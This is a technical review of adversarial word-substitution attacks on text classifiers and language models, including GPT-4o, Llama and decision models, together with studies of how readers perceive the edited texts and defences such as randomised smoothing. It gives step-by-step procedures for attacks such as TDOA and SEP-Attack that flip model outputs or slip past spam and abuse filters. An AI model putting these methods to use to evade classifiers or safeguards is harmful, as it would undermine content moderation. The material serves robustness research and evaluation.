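Yoo and colleagues held the filters fixed and varied the search method. In 2024, Zhan and colleagues instead kept the search method fixed and changed one part of the search space at a time. They attacked BERT on AG News, MR and SST-2 with a ranked greedy search. On MR and SST-2 they also used full greedy search, which was too slow for the longer news texts. Each result is the average of two runs of 500 texts.

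The edited texts were judged by four automatic measures: the number of words changed, the USE similarity to the original, the rise in perplexity, and the number of new grammatical errors found by LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker.

### One constraint at a time

Raising the maximum number of candidates from 10 to 50 on AG News more than doubled the queries and modestly increased the attack's success. The attack also changed 15% fewer words, probably because a larger set of candidates more often includes a substitute strong enough to replace two weaker ones. The other quality measures improved by only 1% to 5%.

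Filters generally lowered the success rate, but their effects on quality were mixed.

| Filter | Success rate | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | lower, more so with USE than with BERTScore | most measures | grammatical errors in some tests on MR and SST-2, with USE thresholds above 0.90 |
| Word similarity | lower | varied between tests | grammatical errors; with full greedy search, sometimes all the other measures too |
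| Same part of speech | lower | perplexity | grammatical errors; usually also words changed and similarity, slightly |
| Stop words excluded | usually lower | perplexity, grammatical errors and words changed, in most tests | very little |

Attacked texts had more grammatical errors with a part-of-speech filter than without one, even though the filter is meant to prevent such errors. This is possibly because the filter leaves fewer candidates, so the attack has to change more words, and each change can introduce an error.

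For the word-similarity filter, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found a likely cause. In the counter-fitted vectors, other forms of a word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", tend to be closer to it than its true synonyms. A higher threshold therefore removes good synonyms before it removes wrong verb endings.

The grammar counts are rough. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to the wrong form. LanguageTool then detected only 0.97 errors per text.

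### Eight attacks in a strict and a loose search space

Zhan and colleagues used their results to define two standard search spaces, both of which allow up to 20 candidates per word. The strict space takes its candidates from HowNet, excludes stop words and requires a BERTScore of at least 0.95, but does not filter by word similarity or part of speech. The loose space takes its candidates from RoBERTa, which predicts masked words as BERT does, and has no filters.

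They then ran eight existing attacks against BERT in both spaces and in each attack's own space. The table shows the success rates on AG News.

| Attack | Strict space | Own space | Loose space |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 9.66% | 17.87% | 81.62% |
| TextBugger | 10.84% | 54.38% | 87.26% |
| TextFooler | 8.33% | 50.63% | 85.15% |
| PWWS | 20.77% | 46.46% | 82.11% |
| Genetic attack | 14.84% | 25.96% | 37.19% |
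| Faster genetic attack | 20.91% | 16.49% | 41.75% |
| Improved genetic attack | 21.07% | 32.98% | 50.18% |
| Particle swarm | 25.61% | 56.84% | 94.04% |

BAE, TextBugger and TextFooler all rank words by importance and then replace them greedily. Their success rates range from 18% to 54% when each attack uses its own search space. When they share a search space, their rates are within three percentage points of each other in the strict space and six in the loose one. Most of the difference between these three attacks therefore came from their candidate replacements and filters.

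The ranking of the attacks also changes. TextFooler falls from third place in its own space to last in the strict one, while the faster genetic attack rises from last to third. The genetic attack does better in the strict space than in its own, probably because its own space allows only eight candidates per word.

The choice of search method still matters within a given search space. Particle swarm optimisation came first in all three columns, even though the researchers had cut its population and number of iterations to ten each. In the strict space, it needed 9,147 queries for each success, counting those used in failed attacks, compared with 947 for TextFooler. TextFooler needed 482 in its own space, so stricter filters can roughly double the number of queries needed for each success.

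TextFooler changed 6% of the words in the strict space, 23% in its own and 28% in the loose one. (The paper labels these figures as numbers of words, but some of those for MR are higher than the average review's word count, so they must be percentages.) Perplexity rose by 52%, 445% and 219% respectively, so the loose space gave more fluent texts than TextFooler's own filters did, but it doesn't prevent an attack from replacing "good" with "bad". These tests involved no human readers, so they can't show how many of the successful attacks kept the correct label.

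### Thresholds that readers accept

Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label that readers choose. In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked readers whether the changes preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and counted an average of 4 as a pass. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack 2.70. Judges asked to tell edited MR reviews from real ones were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

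The researchers then used human judgements to set new thresholds, 0.9 for word similarity and 0.98 for USE similarity, and added LanguageTool as a third filter. With these filters, TextFooler's average meaning score rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset, and the judges' accuracy fell to 58.8%. The next table shows the success rates against BERT, including tests that dropped one of the new thresholds.

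| Dataset | Original filters | New filters | New filters without word similarity | New filters without sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The word threshold reduced attack success the most. On IMDB, the attack without it succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold at 0.98. Removing the grammar checker raised success by less than two percentage points on every dataset.

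A more thorough search recovered very little of the loss. On MR with the new filters, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of texts using 4,432 queries, while TextFooler's ranking succeeded on 10.6% using 27.

Valid attacks may exist for more than 5% to 15% of texts, despite these low success rates. Berger and colleagues showed that most words have no candidates left at a word similarity threshold of 0.9. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) object that thresholds this high also reject swaps that readers consider valid.

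### Is BERT robust to valid substitutions?

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers about individual word swaps instead of whole texts, because they think people who compare two long documents tend to call them similar without examining the few words that differ. For each of four attacks, workers saw 100 swaps with some surrounding text and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

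| Attack | Average score | Swaps rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE did worst despite having the strictest sentence-similarity filter of the four.

To get from swaps to whole texts, the paper counts an adversarial example as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If a share $q$ of an attack's swaps is valid and $p(i)$ is the probability that it makes $i$ swaps, the estimated share of valid examples is

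$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q$ at 24%, a text with two swaps has a 6% chance of being valid, and one with four has a 0.3% chance. The estimated share of valid attacks is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so the paper claims that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. If good swaps tend to occur together, the true share is higher. The researchers expect it to be lower, because readers may reject a text with several changes even if each is acceptable alone. The definition is also strict, since a review can lose some of its meaning in one phrase and still be clearly negative.

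TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original. The table shows how the attack's success rate depends on this choice and on the thresholds.

| Word similarity | USE similarity | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 to the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 to the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
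| 0.7 | 0.90 to the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 to the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

As implemented, the filter barely affected success. Comparing with the original instead removed most of the successful attacks on AG News and almost half of those on Yelp. (Zhan and colleagues list the threshold as 0.5. An angle of 0.5 radians has a cosine of 0.88, so the two figures may describe the same setting.)

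Hauser and colleagues also found that the attacks tend to insert rare words. The median word that TextFooler replaced on AG News occurred 736 times in the training set, while the median replacement occurred only 18 times. They therefore trained BERT on extra texts with random neighbours in place of important words. This lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp.

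Another defence makes eight randomly altered copies of each input and adds up the model's outputs. It reduced the success rates to below 5%, but the attacks had targeted the model without this step. An attacker who could query the complete system might succeed more often.

The claim that BERT is robust therefore holds for TextFooler's search under fairly strict filters, but it is weaker for other searches and search spaces. In Zhan and colleagues' strict search space, particle swarm optimisation still succeeded on 26% of AG News texts and 47% of MR reviews, although an unknown share of those edits changed the text's correct label.

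### How many substitutes are synonyms

Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps that PWWS made in AG News texts. Although all the candidates came from WordNet, only 20% of the swaps used a synonym for the word's sense in the sentence. Another 75% used a synonym for a different sense, and about 4% used a different form of the same word. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", for example, WordNet lists "commend" under the correct sense and "urge" under another.

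Other sources contained even fewer synonyms. The next table shows the average make-up of 30 candidates for words that TextFooler had replaced. "BERT, word visible" means BERT predicts the word without masking it.

| Source | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
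| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The count depends on WordNet, which omits many usable near-synonyms, and on a program that predicts which sense of a word a sentence uses. Some of the words under "everything else" may therefore be acceptable. In Hauser and colleagues' ratings, readers accepted a larger share of TextFooler's swaps than you would expect from these figures.

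The usual filters don't reliably separate good candidates from bad ones. Filtering by word similarity removes antonyms almost perfectly but is only slightly better than chance at telling right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense ones. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per text, sentence similarity measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder stayed about as high with antonyms as with synonyms. Even with random common words, it stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower.

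### How a stronger search exploits a weak filter

A search has no way to check whether an edit has changed the correct label. An accurate classifier's output should change sharply when a review's sentiment changes, so the edits that a meaning filter wrongly admits are often the ones that raise the search's score most.

Suppose a filter admits 100 edits of a review, of which 95 preserve the label and five change it. Each of the 95 has a 1% chance of flipping the model's prediction, and each of the five has a 60% chance. An attack that tries one random edit succeeds on 4% of reviews, and about a quarter of those successes are valid, meaning that the edit preserves the label. An attack that tries all 100 edits succeeds on over 99% of reviews, but if it returns the edit with the largest effect, that edit will almost always be one of the five that change the label. The success rate is then 25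 times higher, but the attack still produces valid examples for less than 1% of reviews.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the filters directly. According to Chiang and Lee, it inserts antonyms while keeping the sentence encoder's similarity score as high as possible. Ordinary attacks can also exploit the filters' weaknesses without being designed to. In Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, many of the remaining successes were wrong verb forms, which have word vectors close to those of the correct forms and which LanguageTool often misses. The reported rate of zero new grammatical errors therefore reflects LanguageTool's failure to detect them.

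A stronger search doesn't always produce worse texts, since stricter filters leave fewer bad edits for it to find. On MR with the tightened filters, readers gave the genetic algorithm's texts an average meaning score of 4.11, compared with 4.06 for the greedy search.

### What readers notice

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on DistilBERT, using film and business reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five edited and five original texts, labelled the sentiment of each and judged whether a computer had altered it.

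Participants chose the correct label for 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the edited ones. They suspected 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the edited texts. The table gives the results for each attack. CLARE uses a masked language model, and the 2018 Kuleshov attack is a greedy search.

| Attack | Readers chose the correct label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% | 59.1% |
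| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

The source of an attack's candidate words predicts validity better than its type of search. TextFooler and the two genetic attacks use counter-fitted vectors, and their texts kept the label about as often as unedited ones. The three attacks that use masked language models did much worse, and readers were barely more accurate than guessing on texts from BAE and CLARE. Particle swarm optimisation is a population method like the genetic attacks, but it takes its words from HowNet, and readers suspected its texts most often. Zhan and colleagues' strict space also draws on HowNet, and they designed it, using only automatic measures, to produce unnoticeable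 edits.

TextFooler's 86% is compatible with the estimate that only 4% of its examples are valid, because the two studies measured different things. Readers can usually still tell whether an edited review is positive, even though its wording no longer means quite the same thing.

When participants knew how many words the attack had changed, they identified 52% of the changed words. Changing more words made texts more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the correct label. A low perturbation rate is therefore poor evidence that a text's correct label stayed the same.

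Dyrmishi and colleagues also report, to their surprise, that readers were less suspicious of texts with grammatical errors. The questionnaire asked whether a text "respects grammar rules", so a "yes" meant no errors. Readers suspected 45% of the texts that got a "yes" and 73% of those that got a "no". If the analysis took "yes" to mean that a text had errors, then readers were in fact more suspicious of texts with errors, as one would expect.

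Writing valid attacks is hard for people too. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people edit film reviews under strict rules. According to other readers, only 58% of the edits that fooled the classifier kept the original sentiment. The machine-generated texts were about as natural and grammatical as the human ones.

In the 2026 test of LBA on short reviews, readers chose the original label about as often as in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Automatic measures remain common. *Q-FAKER* (2025), an attack that makes no queries to its victim model, scores its texts by USE similarity, perplexity and added grammatical errors.

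### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states the standard view that readers must not easily notice an attack. It also says that researchers use automatic measures because human checks cost too much. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* accepts visible errors only when the aim is to make a model more robust.

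In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) challenge the view that perturbations should be imperceptible in security research. They argue that most papers mix several purposes, including security, evaluation and data augmentation, and develop methods that real attackers would find impractical. They propose testing attacks on security tasks and judging them by what attackers want. Their benchmark, Advbench, includes tasks such as detecting spam, toxic language and disinformation. Their attack uses simple heuristic rules, and they report that it has more practical value than earlier methods.

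*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym substitution implausible for spammers and people posting on social media, and studies changes to spelling and spacing instead. A spammer who wants a link to reach an inbox may not care that the message looks odd.

Dyrmishi and colleagues answer that spam, phishing and fake news still have to work on people after getting past a filter. A phishing email with strange wording may reach its target and still fail. But this argument depends on the attacker's goal. A fake news story has to be believable, while an insult can offend even if it looks tampered with. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download a pirated document and don't mind that someone altered it to avoid detection.

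Both sides therefore need the harmful content to survive the edits. They disagree about whether the text must also look natural, and the answer depends on the attack. The measures below suit the main purposes.

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Comparing search methods | success rate with the same search space and query budget |
| Measuring robustness to harmless rewording | share of texts with a successful edit that readers give the original label |
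| Testing a spam or abuse filter | share of harmful texts that pass the filter and still convey their message |
| Testing a phishing or fake news filter | the same share, counting only texts that readers don't suspect |
| Adversarial training | the trained model's accuracy on unedited texts and under attack |

Zhan and colleagues recommend their loose space for measuring robustness and for producing training data. A success rate from that space overstates a model's weakness unless readers check the labels. Training on an example that changes "good" to "bad" but keeps the old label would teach the model a mistake.

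Adversarial training experiments give mixed support for preferring a few high-quality adversarial examples to many weaker ones. From the MR training set, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and the version with tighter constraints produced only 825. Morris and colleagues found that adding the larger set to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited reviews, while adding the smaller set slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly more robust.

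Hauser and colleagues added over 100,000 TextFooler examples to the training data for AG News, which cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 56.2%. On Yelp, adding almost 180,000 examples raised the rate from 90.5% to 95.1%. Their random substitutions, which involve no search, gave lower success rates on both datasets and took less than a fifth of the time. Generating new attacks throughout training lowered the success rate on AG News the most, to 34.5%, but took 160 hours, compared with under six for random substitution.

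## Large language models as targets

Most of the victim models discussed so far were trained for one classification task. A large language model can classify texts without such training. The user writes a prompt that lists the labels and includes the text, the model answers in words, and a program matches the answer to a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls such a model a zero-shot classifier.

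### What changes for the search

Commercial chat models usually return only an answer, so the attacker has label-only access. The attacker also pays for every query and faces two problems that rarely arise with BERT.

A large language model's answers can vary between runs because it usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose an unedited text gets a different label in 5% of runs. An attack that stops at the first changed label would then report a false success 5% of the time with one query, 23% with five and 92% with 50. In attacks that repair a heavily edited text, one lucky answer can also make a bad repair look safe. The attacker can check by repeating each query, but this multiplies the number of queries.

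The second problem is that the model may give an answer that isn't on the list of labels. For example, a model asked to choose among six emotions, including "joy", may answer "happy". A program that compares exact words would count this as a changed label, although the two answers mean nearly the same thing.

### From BERT to GPT-4o

Guo and colleagues also attacked three chat models in their tests of LBA, the label-only attack from July 2026. The table shows success rates at their smallest budgets and, in brackets, the share of words that LBA changed.

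| Victim model | MR, 50 queries | Yelp, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% (14.0%) | 97.1% (8.2%) |
| Llama 2 | 89.6% (14.9%) | 63.1% (12.9%) |
| Vicuna | 96.6% (11.4%) | 74.7% (9.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% (19.8%) | 50.7% (22.3%) |

Replacing words with random synonyms changes BERT's label on almost every Yelp review but GPT-4o's on only half, and the successful attacks on GPT-4o replace more than a fifth of the words. The paper gives the version of GPT-4o as "GPT-4o-mini-tts", the name of a smaller text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model produced the GPT-4o results.

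Guo and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to classify the texts that LBA had edited to fool BERT. They did this to check whether the edits preserved meaning, but it also tests whether the edits transfer to another model. On Yelp, GPT-4o correctly labeled 94.7% of the edited reviews, compared with 98.4% of the originals. On MR, its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 66.2%.

Human readers chose the original label for 70.4% of the MR texts, about as often as GPT-4o did, so the model's fall in accuracy there may not be a failure. On IMDB, both scored over 90%. The comparison is rough because the readers saw texts made with a larger budget. Still, GPT-4o seems to make mistakes about as often as people do, which suggests that many of these edits changed the sentiment or made it unclear.

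Liang and colleagues describe zero-shot models as highly vulnerable and fine-tuned ones as robust, but the zero-shot model on which their attack succeeded most often was usually wrong even before the attack.

### TDOA: attacking labels that change

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, designed an attack for victims whose labels are not fixed. TDOA replaces the victim's many possible answers with a few broad groups and searches on a substitute model that predicts the group:

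1. Query the victim with 50 texts and record its answers.
2. Convert each text and its answer into vectors, and sort the pairs into three clusters.
3. Train the substitute to predict a text's cluster.
4. For a text to be attacked, find the cluster whose average vector is farthest from it.
5. Delete each word in turn, and rank the words by how much their deletion raises the substitute's probability for that farthest cluster.
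6. Replace words in this order, choosing the synonym that raises the probability most. Stop when the substitute's prediction changes or the similarity to the original falls to 0.94.
7. Send the result to the victim.

Steps 5 and 6 are ordinary greedy search with a deletion ranking, but they don't query the victim model. If "joy", "love" and "happy" fall in one cluster, a text pushed out of that cluster should lose all three labels.

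The next table gives success rates on Emotion and on SST-5, a set of film reviews labelled on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Average queries per text are in brackets. CE Attack prompts the model to output its confidence and uses that as a rough score. Emoji Attack adds emoji instead of replacing words.

| Attack | Emotion, GPT-4o | Emotion, GPT-4.1 | SST-5, GPT-4o | SST-5, GPT-4.1 |
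|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA, one text | 40.8% (1) | 50.3% (1) | 32.0% (1) | 50.8% (1) |
| TDOA, up to five texts | 63.7% (5) | 75.2% (5) | 56.1% (5) | 80.7% (5) |
| CE Attack | 58.0% (17) | 60.3% (15) | 55.6% (12) | 66.8% (16) |
| Emoji Attack | 49.9% (9) | 46.0% (10) | 49.6% (10) | 45.3% (9) |
| LimeAttack | 23.1% (26) | 24.9% (26) | 31.1% (25) | 30.5% (26) |

With one query, TDOA averaged 45.53% on Emotion and 41.41% on SST-5 over the two models. In Wang and colleagues' results, CE Attack and Emoji Attack both had higher averages, and neither used more than 17 queries per text on average. This doesn't fit their statement that single-query TDOA beat the methods limited to fewer than 30 queries and trailed only those with unrestricted queries. The results for HQA-Attack and LeapAttack against GPT-4.1 are identical on both datasets, including the query counts, so one set is probably a copying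 error.

TDOA's query counts also leave out the 50 queries used to label the training texts. This omission matters little in an attack on thousands of texts, but in an attack on ten it understates the count by five queries per text.

The success rates are harder to interpret than the query counts. The attack counts any changed answer as a success, so a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as much as a change to "negative". The paper also doesn't report how often the answer changed when the same unedited text was submitted twice. Some successes could therefore be due to chance, and trying five texts makes this more likely.

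It is also unclear how much the substitute learns. With the published settings, training on 50 texts takes six updates, two in each of three passes, which would teach a model very little unless it had been pretrained. Replacing the substitute with Claude lowered the results by about 23% on average. But Claude doesn't return the probabilities that TDOA's ranking needs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the clusters.

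Asking GPT-4o to paraphrase each text before classification weakened the attack. On the Emotion dataset, its success rate fell from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% against GPT-4.1. A warning in the prompt about adversarial texts helped less, reducing the rates to 34.0% and 45.6%.

### SEP-Attack: transfer without labels from the victim

TDOA needs the victim model's answers to train its substitute. A pure transfer attack doesn't need them, because it relies on the victim having the same weaknesses as the attacker's local models.

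Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, use four local models together. They measure the models' joint confidence in the correct label $y$ as

$$\delta(x') = \sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n\left(P_n(y|x') - \max_{i \neq y} P_n(i|x')\right)$$

where $P_n$ is the probability from model $n$ and $w_n$ is its weight. The attacker can't know which local model most resembles the victim, so the attack repeats the search with four very different sets of weights:

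1. Delete each word to estimate its importance, then draw a replacement order at random that favours important words.
2. Replace words with the synonyms that lower $\delta$ most, until the text exceeds a distance of 0.20 from the original.
3. Restore the least useful replacements until the distance is at most 0.15. Save the text and repeat from step 1, ten times in all.
4. From the 40 saved texts, choose the ten whose close variants also have low confidence, and try them on the victim.

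The last step assumes that a text is unlikely to fool another model if it fools the local models only with one exact wording. The distance is presumably the share of words changed.

SEP-Attack, using four other models as substitutes for BERT, succeeded against BERT on 70.2% of MR texts, 58.8% of AG News, 93.0% of Yelp and 99.1% of IMDB with at most ten queries. The best of six query-based attacks, with 100 queries each, reached 63.1%, 40.5%, 45.9% and 45.4% on the same datasets. The next table shows the results against language models, where the older methods are two earlier transfer attacks.

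| Victim model | AG News: SEP-Attack | AG News: better older method | Yelp: SEP-Attack | Yelp: better older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 38.7% | 18.8% | 65.0% | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.6% | 20.4% | 72.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 15.6% | 64.4% | 16.3% |

The attack also fooled Google Cloud's sentiment service on 75.3% of a sample of 100 Yelp reviews, and Alibaba Cloud's on 64.1%.

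Much of this strength probably comes from the amount of editing. An attack that queries the victim can stop at the first flipped label, but a transfer attack gets no such feedback, so SEP-Attack tends to make as many edits as it is allowed. In a 152-word Yelp review, that is about 23 words if the distance measures the share of words changed. LBA changed about 8% of the words in Yelp reviews, and its edits hardly affected GPT-4o.

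The two new parts of the search add little. On AG News, the success rate was 58.8% with both, 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the final selection. The full attack's success rate on Yelp is 99.1% in the ablation but 93.0% in the main results, and 99.1% is the figure for IMDB. If 93.0% is correct, the final selection adds 0.3 percentage points on Yelp rather than 6.4.

Some published adversarial examples change the meaning of the original text. In one IMDB review, "engaging story" became "implicate story" and "good performances" became "adequate performances". The second change weakens the praise, so a model that rates the altered review lower may be correct.

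### Real flips, unclear texts and chance

It can be hard to tell whether a word substitution has misled a model or changed the meaning of the sentence. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents an example of a model misled by a near-synonym. A language model labelled a sentence positive when it said that an airline's response to delayed flights was "thoughtful and showed genuine concern", but changed its answer to "mixed" when "polite" replaced "thoughtful". "Polite" is fainter praise, so a careful reader might also hesitate, and the new answer is not clearly a mistake.

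In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real mistakes from such cases, using models released in 2026. Their main victim model, Jev, is a decision model. It takes instructions and a list of options, as a prompted chat model does, but returns a probability for each option instead of text. An attacker therefore gets scores again and can use TextFooler or particle swarm optimisation without changes.

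They attacked Jev with both of these, and also with misspellings and with rewritten or added sentences. They then gave the same edited texts to five other decision models. An edited text counted as valid only if GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both found the correct answer without being shown it. The table shows success rates before and after this label check, counting a request as a success if any of its edited versions worked.

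| Task | Jev, before → after | Five other models, before | Five other models, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.9% → 73.5% | 65–78% | 17–39% |
| Spam messages | 81.2% → 64.6% | 22–56% | 10–44% |
| Choosing the relevant passage | 98.0% → 20.4% | 69–95% | 7–23% |
| Choosing a function to call | 3.3% → 3.3% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| All tasks and formats | 69.7% → 36.6% | 39–52% | 13–23% |

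Nearly half of the apparent successes on Jev failed the check, as did more than half of those on most of the other models. The results also depended heavily on the task. Almost no edit made a model choose the wrong function, perhaps because a request for a particular function contains more clues than a short film review.

These figures combine all kinds of edit, so they are an upper limit on what word substitution alone achieved in these tests. The check can also wrongly reject or accept an edit. It rejects any edit that fools both checking models as well as Jev, even if a person would accept it. On hard questions, the checking models may fail on the unedited text too. They can also agree on a label that people would reject, and these results predate the human review that Lan and colleagues used for their final test set.

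To measure how often Jev's answers change by chance, they sent it each unedited request eight times, roughly matching the number of edited versions per request. Some answers changed, but in all 16 groups of data the attacks caused errors on more requests than the reruns did. Chance therefore doesn't explain the attacks' overall success, though it may explain some individual errors.

The final test set contains 141 edits that passed human review. All 24 decision models not used to choose the edits made errors on it, and the most resistant was wrong on 11.4% of the edits it was scored on. These error rates aren't typical of ordinary attacks, because the researchers favoured edits that had already fooled several models.

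The evidence on chat models is older, since the newest one attacked in any of these studies is GPT-4.1, from April 2025. None of the studies tests synonym substitution on chat models released in 2026, and the results for decision models may not apply to them.

### What certification achieves

Certification methods that analyse a network's internal calculations are impractical for a model behind a paid interface, so CluCERT uses randomised smoothing, which needs only the model's answers. It proceeds as follows:

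1. Ask a language model to rank the words by importance, and keep only the most important.
2. Make 1,000 versions of the shortened text, each with a random selection of words replaced by synonyms.
3. Group the versions by meaning and keep the largest group.
4. Classify every remaining version and take the majority label.

An attacker who changes a few words can affect only the versions that keep at least one of those words. If each version keeps $s$ of the text's $n$ words and the attacker changes $d$, the share of affected versions is

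$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

With two labels, the majority label cannot change if its share of the vote minus $\Delta$, the share of versions affected, is above one half. Suppose a text has ten words, each version keeps three, and 95% of the versions get the label "positive". Changing one word affects 30% of the versions, which leaves at least 65% positive. Changing two affects 53%, which could leave 42%. The certified radius, the number of changes that the guarantee covers, is therefore one word.

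Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for an older method that masks words. Even these small guarantees require up to 1,000 classifications per text. They apply only to the majority vote, so they don't cover a single ordinary call to GPT-3.5.

The proof also seems to have a gap. The formula assumes that the attacker's word has no influence on a version that replaces it. This is true if a mask hides the word, but CluCERT replaces it with a synonym, and the attacker's word determines which synonyms are available. The attacker's word could also change which words the first step keeps. The published radii may therefore be too large.

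Even a correct certificate would not show that the label is right. The definition covers any replacement, including replacing "good" with "terrible", after which an unchanged prediction would be wrong.

CluCERT helped a little against actual attacks. TextBugger's attacks on Vicuna succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 texts with CluCERT, compared with 52.3% with the masking method. Researchers have also used related token searches to attack the safeguards of chat models, and Wang and colleagues tested CluCERT as a defence in that setting too.
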